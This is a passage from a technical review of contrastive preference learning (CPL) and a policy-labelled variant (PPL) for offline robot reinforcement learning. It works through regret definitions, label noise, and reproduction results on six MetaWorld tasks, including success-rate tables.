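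$$\mathcal L_{\text{PPL}}=\mathbb E\left[-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(S_{\text{PPL}}(\sigma^+,\pi^+)-S_{\text{PPL}}(\sigma^-,\pi^-)\right)}}\right],$$

where $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the policies behind the preferred and rejected segments. Besides changing the probabilities of the recorded actions, training now pulls $\pi_\theta$ towards $\pi^+$ and pushes it away from $\pi^-$. Cho and colleagues call this contrastive KL regularisation.

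This can favour actions outside the dataset, as can CPL's push away from rejected actions. Cho and colleagues kept the bias regulariser in their offline experiments, with $\lambda = 0.5$, and applied it to the divergence as well as the log-probability.

PPL corrects the grasping example if labels reflect the behaviour policy's results. For a pair from the weak policy, it subtracts 2 from the grasp's score. If a policy grasps with probability 0.731, the grasp leads by 1 before this correction and trails by 1 after it. PPL then predicts that the labeller prefers the grasp 26.9% of the time, which matches the labels. The best probability of grasping is therefore 0.731 for any mixture of the two policies, provided $\pi_\theta$ has also learned how to act after the grasp.

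PPL's correction causes an error if labels reflect optimal values. The labeller now prefers the grasp 73.1% of the time even in the weak policy's pairs, but PPL still subtracts 2 from the grasp's score. To fit the labels, the learned policy has to make the grasp more likely than it should be. If the subtraction stays at 2, the learned probability of grasping is 0.903 when half the pairs come from the weak policy, 0.936 when three quarters do, and 0.953 when all of them do. CPL learns the right probability in these cases without a policy label.

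PPL is also closer to imitation than it appears from its loss. Cho and colleagues consider using negative regret on the preferred segments as the reward in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. The log-probability in the regret cancels the entropy bonus, leaving only the divergence from the policies that generated those segments, so the learner does best by matching these policies.

The PPL paper adds that PPL is guaranteed to reach the optimal policy if that policy produced all the preferred segments, but acknowledges that this rarely holds in practice. To address this, it proposes collecting new recordings with the improved policy and asking for more labels.

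### Shortcuts and pseudo-labels

Computing $\bar D$ exactly would mean running the behaviour policy from every recorded step to the end of the task. Cho and colleagues avoid this by looking only $L$ steps ahead, dropping the discount, and using the rest of the recorded segment as a single sample of what the policy does next:

$$\bar D(\pi\|\pi_\theta;s_t,a_t)\approx\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi(a_{t+l}|s_{t+l})}{\pi_\theta(a_{t+l}|s_{t+l})}.$$

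Dividing by $L$ keeps the correction on a similar scale to the log-probability, but it also changes what the correction means. With a look-ahead of ten steps, a mistake with a regret of 2 adds only 0.2 to the estimate. PPL has no correction when the look-ahead is zero, so it becomes CPL.

The estimate requires the probability that the behaviour policy gave to each recorded action. A program can save this number while it controls the robot, but older datasets often don't include it. Cho and colleagues then use a pseudo-label: they assume that a deterministic policy produced the segment and would always take the recorded action in each recorded state. The behaviour policy's log-probability drops out, leaving the score

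$$\alpha\sum_t\left(\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)+\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\pi_\theta(a_{t+l}|s_{t+l})\right).$$

This is CPL's score with more weight on later actions. With $L=4$, and leaving out steps beyond the end of the segment, the first four actions have weights of 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75, and all later actions have a weight of 2. The pseudo-label therefore adds no information about who made the recording, and an expert and a beginner who take the same actions in the same states get the same score.

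In the robot experiments, Cho and colleagues found that using pseudo-labels instead of real policy labels lowered performance slightly on homogeneous data but greatly on heterogeneous data. This supports their view that real policy labels help when the data are mixed. The slight drop on homogeneous data also suggests that much of PPL's lead over CPL there has another cause, perhaps the extra weight on later actions.

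### Counting the same mistake twice

Cho and colleagues object that Hejna and colleagues equate negative regret with optimal advantage. The two are the same under Knox and colleagues' definition of regret. Cho and colleagues define regret as the gap between the best possible return and the return that the behaviour policy achieved, and they present this as the conventional meaning.

Knox's version also captures this gap. A standard identity, which Dandekar and colleagues use in one of their proofs, relates the returns of any two policies. Without the entropy bonus, it gives

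$$V^*(s_1)-V^\pi(s_1)=\mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\big(-A^*(s_t,a_t)\big)\right].$$

The left side is the return the behaviour policy loses by not being optimal, and the right side is its average total regret over a complete run, under Knox's definition. A weak policy has high regret because it takes bad actions, each of which adds regret at the step where it happens.

Adding up Cho and colleagues' regret over a segment can count one mistake several times. Suppose a policy makes two perfect moves and then always makes an error on the third that lowers the return by 2. With no discount or entropy bonus, Knox's definition gives regrets of 0, 0 and 2, which sum to the loss. Cho and colleagues' definition gives 2, 2 and 2, because $Q^\pi$ already includes the coming error at the first two steps. These sum to 6, although an optimal policy would have earned only 2 more. The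 practical version of PPL reduces this repetition by averaging over the look-ahead.

CPL therefore doesn't need a policy label to penalize a weak policy for the mistakes that a segment shows. The label matters more for what the policy would have done after the segment ends. If a segment ends just as the gripper closes on the handle, CPL gives full credit for a good grip, even if the policy would have jerked the arm at the next step. This is correct only if the labeller also gives full credit.

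### What the labeller expects to happen next

CPL's assumption suits a labeller who judges each movement on its merits, like a driving instructor who approves of a well-chosen lane change even though the learner will probably stall at the next junction. The instructor needs to know what good driving looks like, but not who is driving.

The simulated labellers in the robot experiments are of this kind. Hejna and colleagues computed their labels from the value function and policy of an expert network that always completed the task. Cho and colleagues also used an expert critic with a 100% success rate, and gave every method the same labels. These labels should depend on the recorded states and actions, not on the behaviour policy. PPL still had higher success rates than CPL on most of their datasets, but the experiments don't reproduce the conflicting labels in Cho and colleagues' argument.

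Cho and colleagues' assumption suits a labeller who judges a segment by how the policy that produced it would finish the task. Some automatic labelling does this. Kim and colleagues describe a common practice in training language models on mathematics, where a program rates an unfinished solution by having a model complete it many times and checking how often the answer is right. A correct but difficult step then gets a low rating if the model usually fails to complete the solution from there. If several models of different ability supply both the steps and the completions, their ratings conflict as the labels do in the grasping example.

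People might judge like this if they watched each recording to the end before comparing short parts of it, or if they knew which controller produced it. With an anonymous clip a few seconds long, they have little basis for estimating $Q^\pi$. They have to imagine what comes next, and Kim and colleagues point out that their preference can reverse depending on whether they imagine a good or a bad continuation.

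Dandekar and colleagues tested the effect of such expectations with clips of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Each person then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair one car drove more cautiously and the other drove faster, in a way that could be dangerous if copied imperfectly.

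After attention checks and balancing, each group had 46 people. Those who saw the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who saw safe driving ($p = 0.015$), although the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis included only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence.

This is evidence that people don't always assume an optimal continuation. But it doesn't show that they use a different continuation for each segment, as PPL does. Each person saw one introductory video, which applied to both clips in every pair, and according to the instructions, the answers would help improve the car. People may have been thinking about how the car would drive after training. A label naming the policy behind each clip wouldn't correct for that, because the relevant policy is the one the labeller imagines the car following.

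Such expectations can be useful. Dandekar and colleagues argue that labellers should assume optimal behaviour if they can give unlimited, error-free labels and the agent can learn and carry out the optimal policy, but should allow for mistakes if the agent will keep making them. In the grid experiment, when half of the moves were random, an agent trained on labels that assumed perfect control learned to walk close to the cliffs, and its average return was −8.45. Labels that allowed for the random moves raised this to −7.36. When only 10% of moves were random, labels that assumed perfect control worked better, with an average return of 3.11 against 1.47.

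## What the robot manipulation experiments show

Two studies tested CPL on the same six simulated robot tasks and got very different results. Hejna and colleagues found that CPL beat the two-phase method P-IQL on most tasks, using recordings from policies that failed about half the time or more. Cho and colleagues largely reproduced CPL's scores on the original data. But when they made new recordings, CPL did worse than P-IQL on almost every task and usually worse than SFT, which only imitates. They attribute this to CPL's optimality assumption, but their new data also differed in several other ways.

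### Recordings from half-trained policies

The experiments use six tasks from MetaWorld, a simulated benchmark for robot arms: moving an object from one bin to another, pressing a button, opening a door, opening a drawer, sliding a plate and sweeping an object into a hole. MetaWorld normally hides the goal's position from the policy. Hejna and colleagues made it visible, because a goal that is both random and hidden makes the reward look random too. They also varied the arm's starting position so the recordings would cover more states.

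For each task, the researchers trained a policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a maximum-entropy reinforcement learning algorithm, and aimed to stop when it succeeded about half the time. They then recorded 2,500 episodes with random noise added to the movements. Success rates in these recordings ranged from 15.6% on Button Press to 60.1% on Drawer Open. Each task had only one behaviour policy, so the study did not test a mixture of strong and weak policies.

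The segments were 64 steps long. The dense dataset had 2,500 segments and labels for every pair, while the sparse one had 20,000 segments and 10,000 comparisons. The labels came from a second SAC policy, the oracle, which always completed the task. Because the simulated tasks are deterministic, the researchers could use a discounted version of the earlier regret formula for deterministic tasks, which needs only the segment's rewards and the oracle's values at the segment's start and end.

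An oracle trained only on good behaviour may be inaccurate in the states that a poor policy reaches. To prevent this, before training the oracle, Hejna and colleagues put all the recordings into its replay buffer, the store of past experience that SAC learns from.

### Success rates on the original data

The table gives success rates in percent for policies that received the positions of the arm and objects as numbers. The first row gives the success rate of the recorded episodes. The second is for a policy that Hejna and colleagues trained to imitate the best 10% of those episodes, ranked by their true reward. The other methods had no access to that reward.

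| Data | Method | Bin Picking | Button Press | Door Open | Drawer Open | Plate Slide | Sweep Into | Mean |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All episodes | None (recordings) | 55.6 | 15.6 | 54.0 | 60.1 | 34.4 | 42.3 | 43.6 |
| Best 10% | Cloning | 62.6 | 18.9 | 57.5 | 61.5 | 39.1 | 49.3 | 48.2 |
| Dense | SFT | 66.9 | 21.6 | 63.3 | 62.6 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 51.3 |
| Dense | P-IQL | 70.6 | 16.2 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 49.6 | 60.6 | 56.2 |
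| Dense | CPL | 80.0 | 24.5 | 80.0 | 83.6 | 61.1 | 70.4 | 66.6 |
| Sparse | SFT | 67.0 | 21.4 | 63.6 | 63.5 | 41.9 | 50.9 | 51.4 |
| Sparse | P-IQL | 75.0 | 19.5 | 79.0 | 76.2 | 55.5 | 73.4 | 63.1 |
| Sparse | CPL | 83.2 | 29.8 | 77.9 | 79.1 | 56.4 | 81.2 | 67.9 |

CPL beat P-IQL on all six tasks with dense labels and on five of the six with sparse labels. Some of the leads are small compared with the variation between training runs. On sparse Plate Slide, for example, CPL scored 56.4 ± 3.9 and P-IQL scored 55.5 ± 4.2. The dense results are clearer, with CPL ahead by 8 to 13 points on every task.

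The comparison with cloning matters most for the dispute about optimality. CPL did much better than a policy cloned from the best 10% of episodes, and cloning only the best 5% gave almost the same mean as cloning the best 10%, at 48.6. CPL must therefore have learned something from the comparisons that it could not have learned by copying the best episodes. The data came from mediocre policies, and the convergence theorem leads us to expect this result when the labels follow optimal values.

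Poor data still limited the results. On Button Press, where few recordings succeeded, CPL reached only 24.5% with dense labels and 29.8% with sparse ones, though no other method did better.

Hejna and colleagues also ran PPO, which could collect new data from the simulated robot. With dense labels, it used 25 times as much data as CPL, averaged 59.9%, and beat CPL only on Bin Picking, by 83.7% to 80.0%. With sparse labels, it beat CPL on Door Open and Plate Slide. They spent a lot of time tuning PPO and still found it difficult, so a well-tuned online method might do better than these figures.

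### Picking the best moment in training

Each success rate in the table is the highest point on an averaged training curve. Hejna and colleagues tested the policy every 5,000 training steps on 25 episodes. They averaged the results over eight neighbouring checkpoints (200 episodes), and then over four training runs.

They chose this rule because supervised methods such as CPL can overfit quickly, while P-IQL often takes much longer. Testing every method after a fixed number of steps could measure CPL after its performance had started to decline. Taking the best checkpoint of each run separately would inflate scores through lucky test episodes, a problem that averaging first reduces.

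The rule still depends on knowing when to stop training. In a run of 500,000 steps, testing every 5,000 steps means testing 100 checkpoints over 2,500 episodes on the robot, as many episodes as the researchers recorded for the dataset. A truly offline learner can't run these tests. The figures measure how well CPL can do if training stops at the right time, so a user without a simulator may get a worse policy.

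### Learning from camera images

Hejna and colleagues repeated the comparison with 64 × 64 pixel images instead of numerical positions. They shifted the images slightly at random during training, a common way to make image-based learning more robust. The results are averages of three training runs per task.

| Data | Method | Bin Picking | Button Press | Door Open | Drawer Open | Plate Slide | Sweep Into | Mean |
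|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dense | SFT | 74.7 | 20.8 | 62.9 | 64.5 | 44.5 | 52.5 | 53.3 |
| Dense | P-IQL | 83.7 | 22.1 | 68.0 | 76.0 | 51.2 | 67.7 | 61.5 |
| Dense | CPL | 80.0 | 27.5 | 73.6 | 80.3 | 57.3 | 68.3 | 64.5 |
| Sparse | SFT | 71.5 | 22.3 | 65.2 | 67.5 | 41.3 | 55.8 | 53.9 |
| Sparse | P-IQL | 80.0 | 27.2 | 74.8 | 80.3 | 54.8 | 72.5 | 64.9 |
| Sparse | CPL | 78.5 | 31.3 | 70.2 | 79.5 | 61.0 | 72.0 | 65.4 |

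P-IQL improved with images, especially on dense data, while CPL's mean score fell slightly. Hejna and colleagues think randomly shifting the images helped P-IQL estimate values better. With sparse labels, the two methods were about equal, though P-IQL scored higher on four of the six tasks.

CPL's advantage in that setting is that it trains 1.6 times faster and uses less than a quarter as many parameters. The first preprint by Hejna and colleagues has the same success rates for CPL, P-IQL, SFT and cloning as the final conference version, which added the PPO results.

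### More labels on the same segments

In the first table, CPL leads P-IQL by about 5 points with sparse labels and 10 with dense ones. The lead is larger on the dense data because P-IQL's mean is 7 points lower there, while CPL's is only slightly lower. Hejna and colleagues suggest that CPL benefits more than P-IQL from having many comparisons per segment, because each one gives its contrastive loss another example. The larger lead is consistent with this, but the dense dataset also had only an eighth as many segments, so the results don't isolate the effect of adding labels.

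In a better-controlled test, the researchers kept 5,000 segments and raised the number of comparisons per segment from 2 to 16. CPL improved on every task except Plate Slide. P-IQL changed less and sometimes got worse, apparently because its reward model no longer fitted the labels well. On Door Open, the reward model's training loss was close to zero with 2 comparisons per segment but about 0.16 with 16. The researchers had tuned every method on 10,000 comparisons and did not retune for this test. P-IQL might have done better with a retuned reward model, though having to retune it is a drawback.

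### Running CPL again

Cho and colleagues first ran the official CPL code, unchanged, on the original datasets. They also trained their own method, PPL, which adds a correction for the behaviour policy to CPL's score.

| Data | Result | Bin Picking | Button Press | Door Open | Drawer Open | Plate Slide | Sweep Into | Mean |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dense | CPL, reported | 80.0 | 24.5 | 80.0 | 83.6 | 61.1 | 70.4 | 66.6 |
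| Dense | CPL, reproduced | 76.0 | 24.9 | 75.5 | 87.6 | 45.3 | 74.5 | 64.0 |
| Dense | PPL | 77.7 | 30.2 | 76.7 | 84.2 | 41.7 | 79.2 | 65.0 |
| Sparse | CPL, reported | 83.2 | 29.8 | 77.9 | 79.1 | 56.4 | 81.2 | 67.9 |
| Sparse | CPL, reproduced | 69.1 | 25.5 | 74.4 | 80.9 | 41.1 | 80.5 | 61.9 |
| Sparse | PPL | 83.0 | 25.4 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 42.9 | 76.0 | 63.1 |

Most results came close to the published ones. The clear exception is Plate Slide, where CPL scored about 15 points lower on both datasets. Its score of 45.3% is below the 49.6% that Hejna and colleagues reported for P-IQL on dense data, but Cho and colleagues did not rerun P-IQL there. Hejna and colleagues warn in their published instructions that the code needs the correct version of MetaWorld. Using a different version might explain the lower scores, but it would have to affect Plate Slide much more than the other tasks.

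Cho and colleagues name only Plate Slide as an exception, but the score on Bin Picking with sparse labels also fell, from 83.2 to 69.1 in the reproduction. The reproduced score has a spread of ±21.4, so at least one training run probably did very badly.

PPL's mean was about one point higher than CPL's on each of these datasets, which is too little to show that PPL's correction helped. This isn't surprising, since one policy made all the recordings for each task.

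### New recordings, including weaker ones

Cho and colleagues then made their own recordings with two policies for each task, one with a success rate of about 50% and the other about 20%. The homogeneous datasets contain only the stronger policy's recordings, while the heterogeneous ones combine both. The researchers again used 64-step segments and noise of the same size, with dense and sparse labels, and reported the peak of the averaged curve.

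The next table shows success rates with dense labels. In each cell, the first figure is for homogeneous data and the second for heterogeneous data.

| Method | Bin Picking | Button Press | Door Open | Drawer Open | Plate Slide | Sweep Into |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT | 39.7 → 18.5 | 71.5 → 63.7 | 48.0 → 26.0 | 56.2 → 32.0 | 64.8 → 62.8 | 70.0 → 53.0 |
| P-IQL | 62.0 → 51.2 | 72.3 → 62.5 | 47.7 → 32.0 | 58.0 → 41.8 | 70.5 → 67.0 | 65.8 → 59.3 |
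| CPL | 22.7 → 1.2 | 64.3 → 49.7 | 29.0 → 17.3 | 54.0 → 26.0 | 65.5 → 59.2 | 69.8 → 51.2 |
| PPL | 83.5 → 59.7 | 79.8 → 73.8 | 39.3 → 25.8 | 69.2 → 58.5 | 64.7 → 69.8 | 72.8 → 57.3 |

On heterogeneous data, CPL came last on all six tasks. It trailed SFT by less than two points on Sweep Into, but it almost never succeeded on Bin Picking, even at the best point in training. Across the six tasks and four new datasets, CPL did worse than P-IQL in 23 of the 24 combinations and worse than SFT in 21. Cloning the preferred segments therefore usually worked better than using CPL's loss to compare them with the rejected ones.

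PPL did better than CPL in 22 of the 24 combinations. It beat P-IQL in 14 and lost to it on Door Open in every dataset, so Cho and colleagues' claim that PPL consistently outperforms the other methods is too strong. However, PPL used only about 6.3% as many parameters as P-IQL.

Averages over the six tasks help to separate the effect of the weaker policy from the effect of the new recordings in general:

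| Method | Dense, homogeneous | Dense, heterogeneous | Sparse, homogeneous | Sparse, heterogeneous |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT | 58.4 | 42.7 | 55.4 | 44.0 |
| P-IQL | 62.7 | 52.3 | 68.7 | 57.8 |
| CPL | 50.9 | 34.1 | 51.1 | 40.4 |
| PPL | 68.2 | 57.5 | 71.7 | 66.2 |

With dense labels, adding the weaker policy's recordings lowered CPL by 17 points, SFT by 16, PPL by 11 and P-IQL by 10. With sparse labels, CPL, SFT and P-IQL each fell by about 11 points, and PPL by about 6. SFT fell about as much as CPL, even though it doesn't score segments and so can't be affected by CPL's assumption about what happens after an action. The simplest explanation for most of the drop is that the average recording became worse.

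CPL lost the largest share of its success rate, about a third with dense labels. PPL also held up unusually well with sparse labels. These results are consistent with CPL having an additional problem that PPL corrects, but the averages aren't enough to identify it.

### Most of the fall came earlier

Much of CPL's decline happened before Cho and colleagues added the weaker policy. On Bin Picking with dense labels, CPL scored 76.0 when they reran it on the original data, 22.7 on the new homogeneous data and 1.2 on the heterogeneous data, so about 70% of the total fall came with the switch to the new homogeneous data. On Door Open, CPL fell from 75.5 to 29.0 and then to 17.3, with about 80% of the fall in the first step. Likelihood mismatch requires different behaviour policies, so differences between the strong and weak policies can't explain the first drop on either task.

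On other tasks, CPL did better with the new homogeneous data, rising from 24.9 to 64.3 on Button Press and from 45.3 to 65.5 on Plate Slide. SFT and P-IQL also improved on both tasks. The original recordings succeeded only 15.6% and 34.4% of the time on these tasks, while Cho and colleagues aimed for about 50% in the new ones. The new recordings were thus better than the old ones for some tasks and apparently much worse for others, even before any mixing.

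The Bin Picking result also suggests that CPL started from a bad policy. CPL spends its first 200,000 steps on cloning before it uses the preference loss. Hejna and colleagues report the peak of an evaluation curve that includes this phase. If Cho and colleagues did the same, the cloned policy averaged at most 1.2% on the heterogeneous data. CPL's loss would then have failed to improve a bad policy, rather than ruining a good one. However, PPL also started from cloning and reached 59.7%.

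### What happens after success

The most important known difference between the recordings is whether they continue after the robot completes the task. The original code cut off every episode at that point so that successful steps would not dominate the segments. Cho and colleagues found this cutoff in the code and chose to keep the full 250-step episodes.

If the arm puts the object in the right bin at step 100 and then stays near it until the end of the episode, 87 of the 187 possible 64-step segments would begin after the object is in place and show an arm with nothing left to do. If the episode ended at step 100, every segment would show the arm working towards the goal.

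This could hurt CPL regardless of who made the recordings. Once the task is complete, resting the arm is close to optimal, so a segment of the arm resting has less regret than one of a clumsy policy approaching the object. The labeller would usually prefer the resting arm, and the states on the way to the object would then appear mostly in rejected segments. As explained earlier, CPL can then push the policy towards actions that appear in no recording.

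SFT would have a related problem, because the preferred segments it clones would contain a lot of resting and fewer good approaches. Its score on dense Bin Picking fell from 66.9 on the original data to 39.7 on the new homogeneous data. P-IQL can partly compensate, because it can pass the high value of a completed task back to the states that lead to it. Its score fell less, from 70.6 to 62.0.

This explanation fits three of the methods but doesn't explain why PPL reached 83.5% on the same Bin Picking segments with the same labels. Cho and colleagues also don't report a run with the cut restored, which would test the explanation directly.

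### Did the new labels still use optimal values?

The argument about likelihood mismatch depends on labels that change with the behaviour policy, but the description of the experiment indicates that these labels didn't. Cho and colleagues used a single expert SAC policy as the critic for every segment, and they say they generated labels the same way as in the original setup. That method uses the oracle's values at the start and end of a segment and the rewards in between, so it would give a segment the same label whether the strong or the weak policy had produced it.

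Their terminology leaves a little doubt about which values the labels used, because they describe the labels as based on "estimated regret" and define regret using the behaviour policy's own value, $Q^\pi$. But computing $Q^\pi$ would require a separate critic for each behaviour policy or many extra runs of it, and they describe neither. The labels almost certainly used estimates of optimal values, as CPL assumes. The experiment therefore shows that CPL is sensitive to its data, but it doesn't show that likelihood mismatch is the cause.

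The labels were probably less accurate than before. Cho and colleagues didn't add the recordings to the critic's replay buffer and retrain it, and they acknowledge that this may have made the labels noisier. A critic trained mainly on its own policy's behaviour would have the least training data from states that only a poor policy reaches. Adding the weaker policy could therefore increase the number of wrong labels, even though the labelling rule doesn't depend on which policy produced a segment. Every method received the same labels, but some methods may be more sensitive to label errors than others.

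On Door Open, PPL achieved the highest return of any method but a fairly low success rate. Cho and colleagues conclude that the task's handwritten reward allows a policy to collect reward without opening the door properly. On such a task, a method can follow the labels well and still have a low success rate.

### Changes to the training

Cho and colleagues changed the training settings as well as the data in their new experiments. Hejna and colleagues had used networks with two layers of 512 units and applied dropout, randomly switching off a quarter of the units during training. They found that dropout helped all the methods. Cho and colleagues used dropout when they reproduced CPL's results, but for their new experiments they turned it off and used layers of 256 units. Removing dropout could matter more for CPL, which overfits easily, than for P-IQL.

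Another change may have altered CPL's loss. In the original experiments, the log-probability of an action was simply the negative squared distance from the policy's preferred movement. Cho and colleagues list a Gaussian policy with a fixed log standard deviation of −1.5. If their code uses the full Gaussian formula, the squared distance is multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{2e^{2(-1.5)}} = \frac{e^3}{2} \approx 10.$$

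Because the temperature $\alpha$ stayed at 0.1, the effect would be the same as raising it to about 1 in the original version. Hejna and colleagues found that CPL worked well on Drawer Open with temperatures of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5, but they did not report a test at 1. A tenfold increase would make the loss treat small differences in distance as strong evidence that the policy already ranks a pair correctly. Most pairs would then have little influence on training, which would concentrate on the pairs the policy ranks wrongly, including those with incorrect labels.

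Cho and colleagues applied these changes to both CPL and PPL, so none of them favours PPL by design. However, the changes make it unsafe to attribute differences between the original study's scores and the new study's scores to the recordings alone.

### Real policy labels and pseudo-labels

The best evidence for policy labels comes from comparing two versions of PPL. Using the same segments and preference labels, Cho and colleagues trained one version with the probabilities that the behaviour policies had given to the recorded actions, and the other with pseudo-labels, which assume that each policy was certain to take the action it took. They ran this comparison on both dense datasets and averaged the learning curves over the six tasks.

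Pseudo-labels lowered performance only slightly on homogeneous data but much more on heterogeneous data, as Cho and colleagues' argument predicts. The missing cut after success and the change in dropout cannot explain this difference, because both versions of PPL used the same data and settings.

It is less clear why the real labels helped. In the sampled form of the PPL loss, the behaviour policy's log-probability is a recorded number that training can't change, so a real label adds a fixed amount to a segment's score. For a given pair, this changes the size of the gradient but not its direction, by changing PPL's confidence about the pair. The real labels therefore affect how much weight PPL gives each comparison and when it stops separating the two segments.

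The fixed amount also depends on how random the behaviour policy was. A more random policy gives its own actions lower probabilities, which raises the score of its segments. Randomness and skill may be correlated in these recordings, but a policy can also be consistently wrong, like the one in the earlier grasping example that always jerks the handle. The benefit could therefore come from correcting for weak policies, or from reweighting the comparisons in a useful way that has little to do with skill.

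The slight drop on homogeneous data also means missing policy labels can't be the main reason CPL's mean there was 17 points lower than PPL's.

Cho and colleagues also trained PPL online on five of the tasks, leaving out Bin Picking. Online training generates its own segments, so the real policy labels are available without extra work. Each comparison paired a segment from the newest policy with one from an earlier policy. PPL started from scratch and performed about as well as PEBBLE, an online method that learns a reward model and begins with unsupervised practice, while using only 8.8% as many parameters. More comparisons generally improved PPL's results, but it was sensitive to which segments were compared. The researchers did not include an online version of CPL, so this experiment can't show how much the policy labels contributed.

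### Separating the possible causes

A direct test of likelihood mismatch would label the same segments from the 20% and 50% policies twice. The first set of labels would follow optimal values, as in both studies. The second would follow Cho and colleagues' definition of regret, with $Q^\pi$ estimated by returning the simulator to a recorded state, taking the recorded action and letting the original behaviour policy finish the task. Everything else would stay the same, including the network, the temperature and the treatment of steps after success.

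If likelihood mismatch is the problem, CPL should do well with the first set of labels and much worse with the second. PPL should have its largest advantage with the second set and might do worse than CPL with the first, as it does in the grasping example. If CPL fails on Bin Picking with both sets, the cause must be the recordings or the training settings.

The test also needs a dataset from a single policy with the same average skill as the mixture. If the two policies contribute equally, that policy would succeed about 35% of the time. Cho and colleagues instead compared the mixture with recordings from the 50% policy, which changes both the number of policies and the average quality of the recordings.

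A useful control for PPL would be to shuffle the recorded action probabilities between segments. The loss would contain the same fixed amounts, but they would no longer match the policies that made the segments. If PPL kept its advantage, that advantage would not come from knowledge of the behaviour policy. Restoring the original cut after success and retraining the critic, one at a time, would show how much each contributed to CPL's fall from 76.0 to 22.7 on Bin Picking.

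## Noisy labels and labels that do not follow regret

CPL's preference model allows for mistakes between segments of similar quality, but three other kinds of error fall outside it:

- A random flip records the opposite of the labeller's choice, for example because someone pressed the wrong key.
- A systematic departure comes from a labeller who judges by something other than regret, such as speed.
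- A computed label can be wrong because the program comparing the segments relies on inaccurate value estimates.

Collecting more labels reduces the harm from random flips, but it makes CPL more confident in a systematic error.

### What random flips do to the policy

Suppose a labeller prefers the better of two actions with probability $P$, and each label then flips with probability $\varepsilon$. The recorded labels favour the better action with probability

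$$(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)P.$$

In the earlier example of the grasp and the nudge, $P$ was 0.731. A flip rate of 0.2 lowers it to 0.639, so with unlimited labels CPL learns to grasp 63.9% of the time instead of 73.1%. The better action remains more likely as long as the flip rate is below one half. A rate of 0.2 is plausible for human labellers. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) puts realistic error rates between 5% and 38% and cites a finding that labellers disagree about 25% of the time.

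With more than two actions, flipped labels can also change how CPL ranks them. Suppose action A's advantage is 5 higher than C's, B's is 2.4 higher than D's, and D's is 2.4 higher than C's. A is then the best action, 0.2 above B. The dataset compares only A with C, B with D, and D with C. At a flip rate of 0.2 and $\alpha = 1$, the gap estimated from the labels is 1.36 between A and C, and 1.10 for each of the other two pairs. CPL adds the two smaller gaps, which places B 2.20 above C and makes B 2.3 times as likely as A. More labels on the same three pairs wouldn't correct this, because flips shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones.

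If the flip rate is known, a simple change to the loss removes the bias. It replaces $-\log P_\theta$, where $P_\theta$ is the probability that CPL assigns to the recorded label, with

$$-\log\big(\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)P_\theta\big).$$

In fitting their reward model, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a labeler answers at random, which is equivalent to a 5% flip rate. Hejna and colleagues' version of CPL has no term for random answers.

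### Fitting the mistakes

With a limited number of labels, a flexible policy can learn the flipped labels. The gradient makes this worse because it can give them much more weight than correct ones. Suppose the policy correctly gives one segment a 95% chance of winning a comparison. A correct label on that pair has a gradient weight of 0.05, and a flipped label has a weight of 0.95, as much as 19 correct labels on equally clear pairs. The corrected loss above, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, would reduce the flipped label's weight to 0.12.

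How easily CPL can fit a flipped label depends on how the comparisons overlap. In the sparse robot data, each segment appears in only one comparison, so no other label on the same segments can contradict a wrong one. If 20% of the 10,000 labels were flipped, a sufficiently flexible policy could fit all 2,000 wrong labels along with the correct ones. In the dense data, each segment appears in 2,499 comparisons, so flipped labels would create contradictions that no policy can satisfy, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The correct labels would usually outweigh the wrong ones.

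A neural network tends to learn patterns shared by many examples before it memorises exceptions, so stopping early can limit the damage from flipped labels. Hejna and colleagues report results from the best point in training, which would hide some of this damage because the policy may not yet have fitted the flipped labels at that point.

### Labels that follow another rule

A labeller who judges by partial return makes a different kind of error. In the earlier drawer example, this labeller picks the direct approach over the drift only half the time, because the drawer stays shut in both. CPL then learns to give the two segments equal scores, however many labels it receives.

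A labeller's expectations about what happens next can cause a similar mismatch. In the grid experiment by Dandekar and colleagues, this mismatch cut CPL's average return by more than half.

Some label errors are partly random but more common on certain kinds of segment. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) simulated errors that depended on the recordings' features, their similarity, or the gap between their scores. The performance of a leading noise-robust method dropped sharply in some settings, and a method with no noise filter did better than it in most settings. A filter designed for evenly spread flips can therefore be worse than no filter when errors follow a pattern.

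### Uncertain labels from an oracle

Simulated labels avoid lapses of attention, but they depend on a trained network's estimates. Hejna and colleagues considered several ways to calculate a segment's regret that are equivalent in theory:

- subtract the estimated $V^*$ from the estimated $Q^*$ at each step;
- use the log-probabilities of the oracle's policy;
- run the oracle's policy from states in the segment and measure the returns;
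- add up the rewards in the segment and use the estimated values of only its first and last states.

The first two of these methods agreed on only 70% to 73% of comparisons. Whenever they disagreed, one of them must have been wrong, so their average error rate was at least 13.5% to 15%. Many of these disagreements may have been on close calls, where a wrong label does little harm.

Hejna and colleagues chose the last method because it reduced variance and usually agreed best with the others. They estimated a state's value by averaging the oracle's $Q$ over 64 actions sampled from its policy. Agreement between methods is only indirect evidence of accuracy, since methods that use the same network can share its errors.

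Dense comparisons don't average out these errors the way they average out random label flips. If the oracle overestimates the value of a segment's first state, the segment's regret looks too high in all 2,499 of its comparisons. The labels are consistent with one another, but they rank the segment too low.

### Human labels on simulated walking and hopping

Hejna and colleagues also tested CPL on human preferences, using recordings from D4RL, a collection of offline datasets. The recordings were of two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker. The medium-expert datasets combine recordings from an expert and a half-trained policy. The medium-replay datasets contain the experience a policy collected while training from scratch to a medium level.

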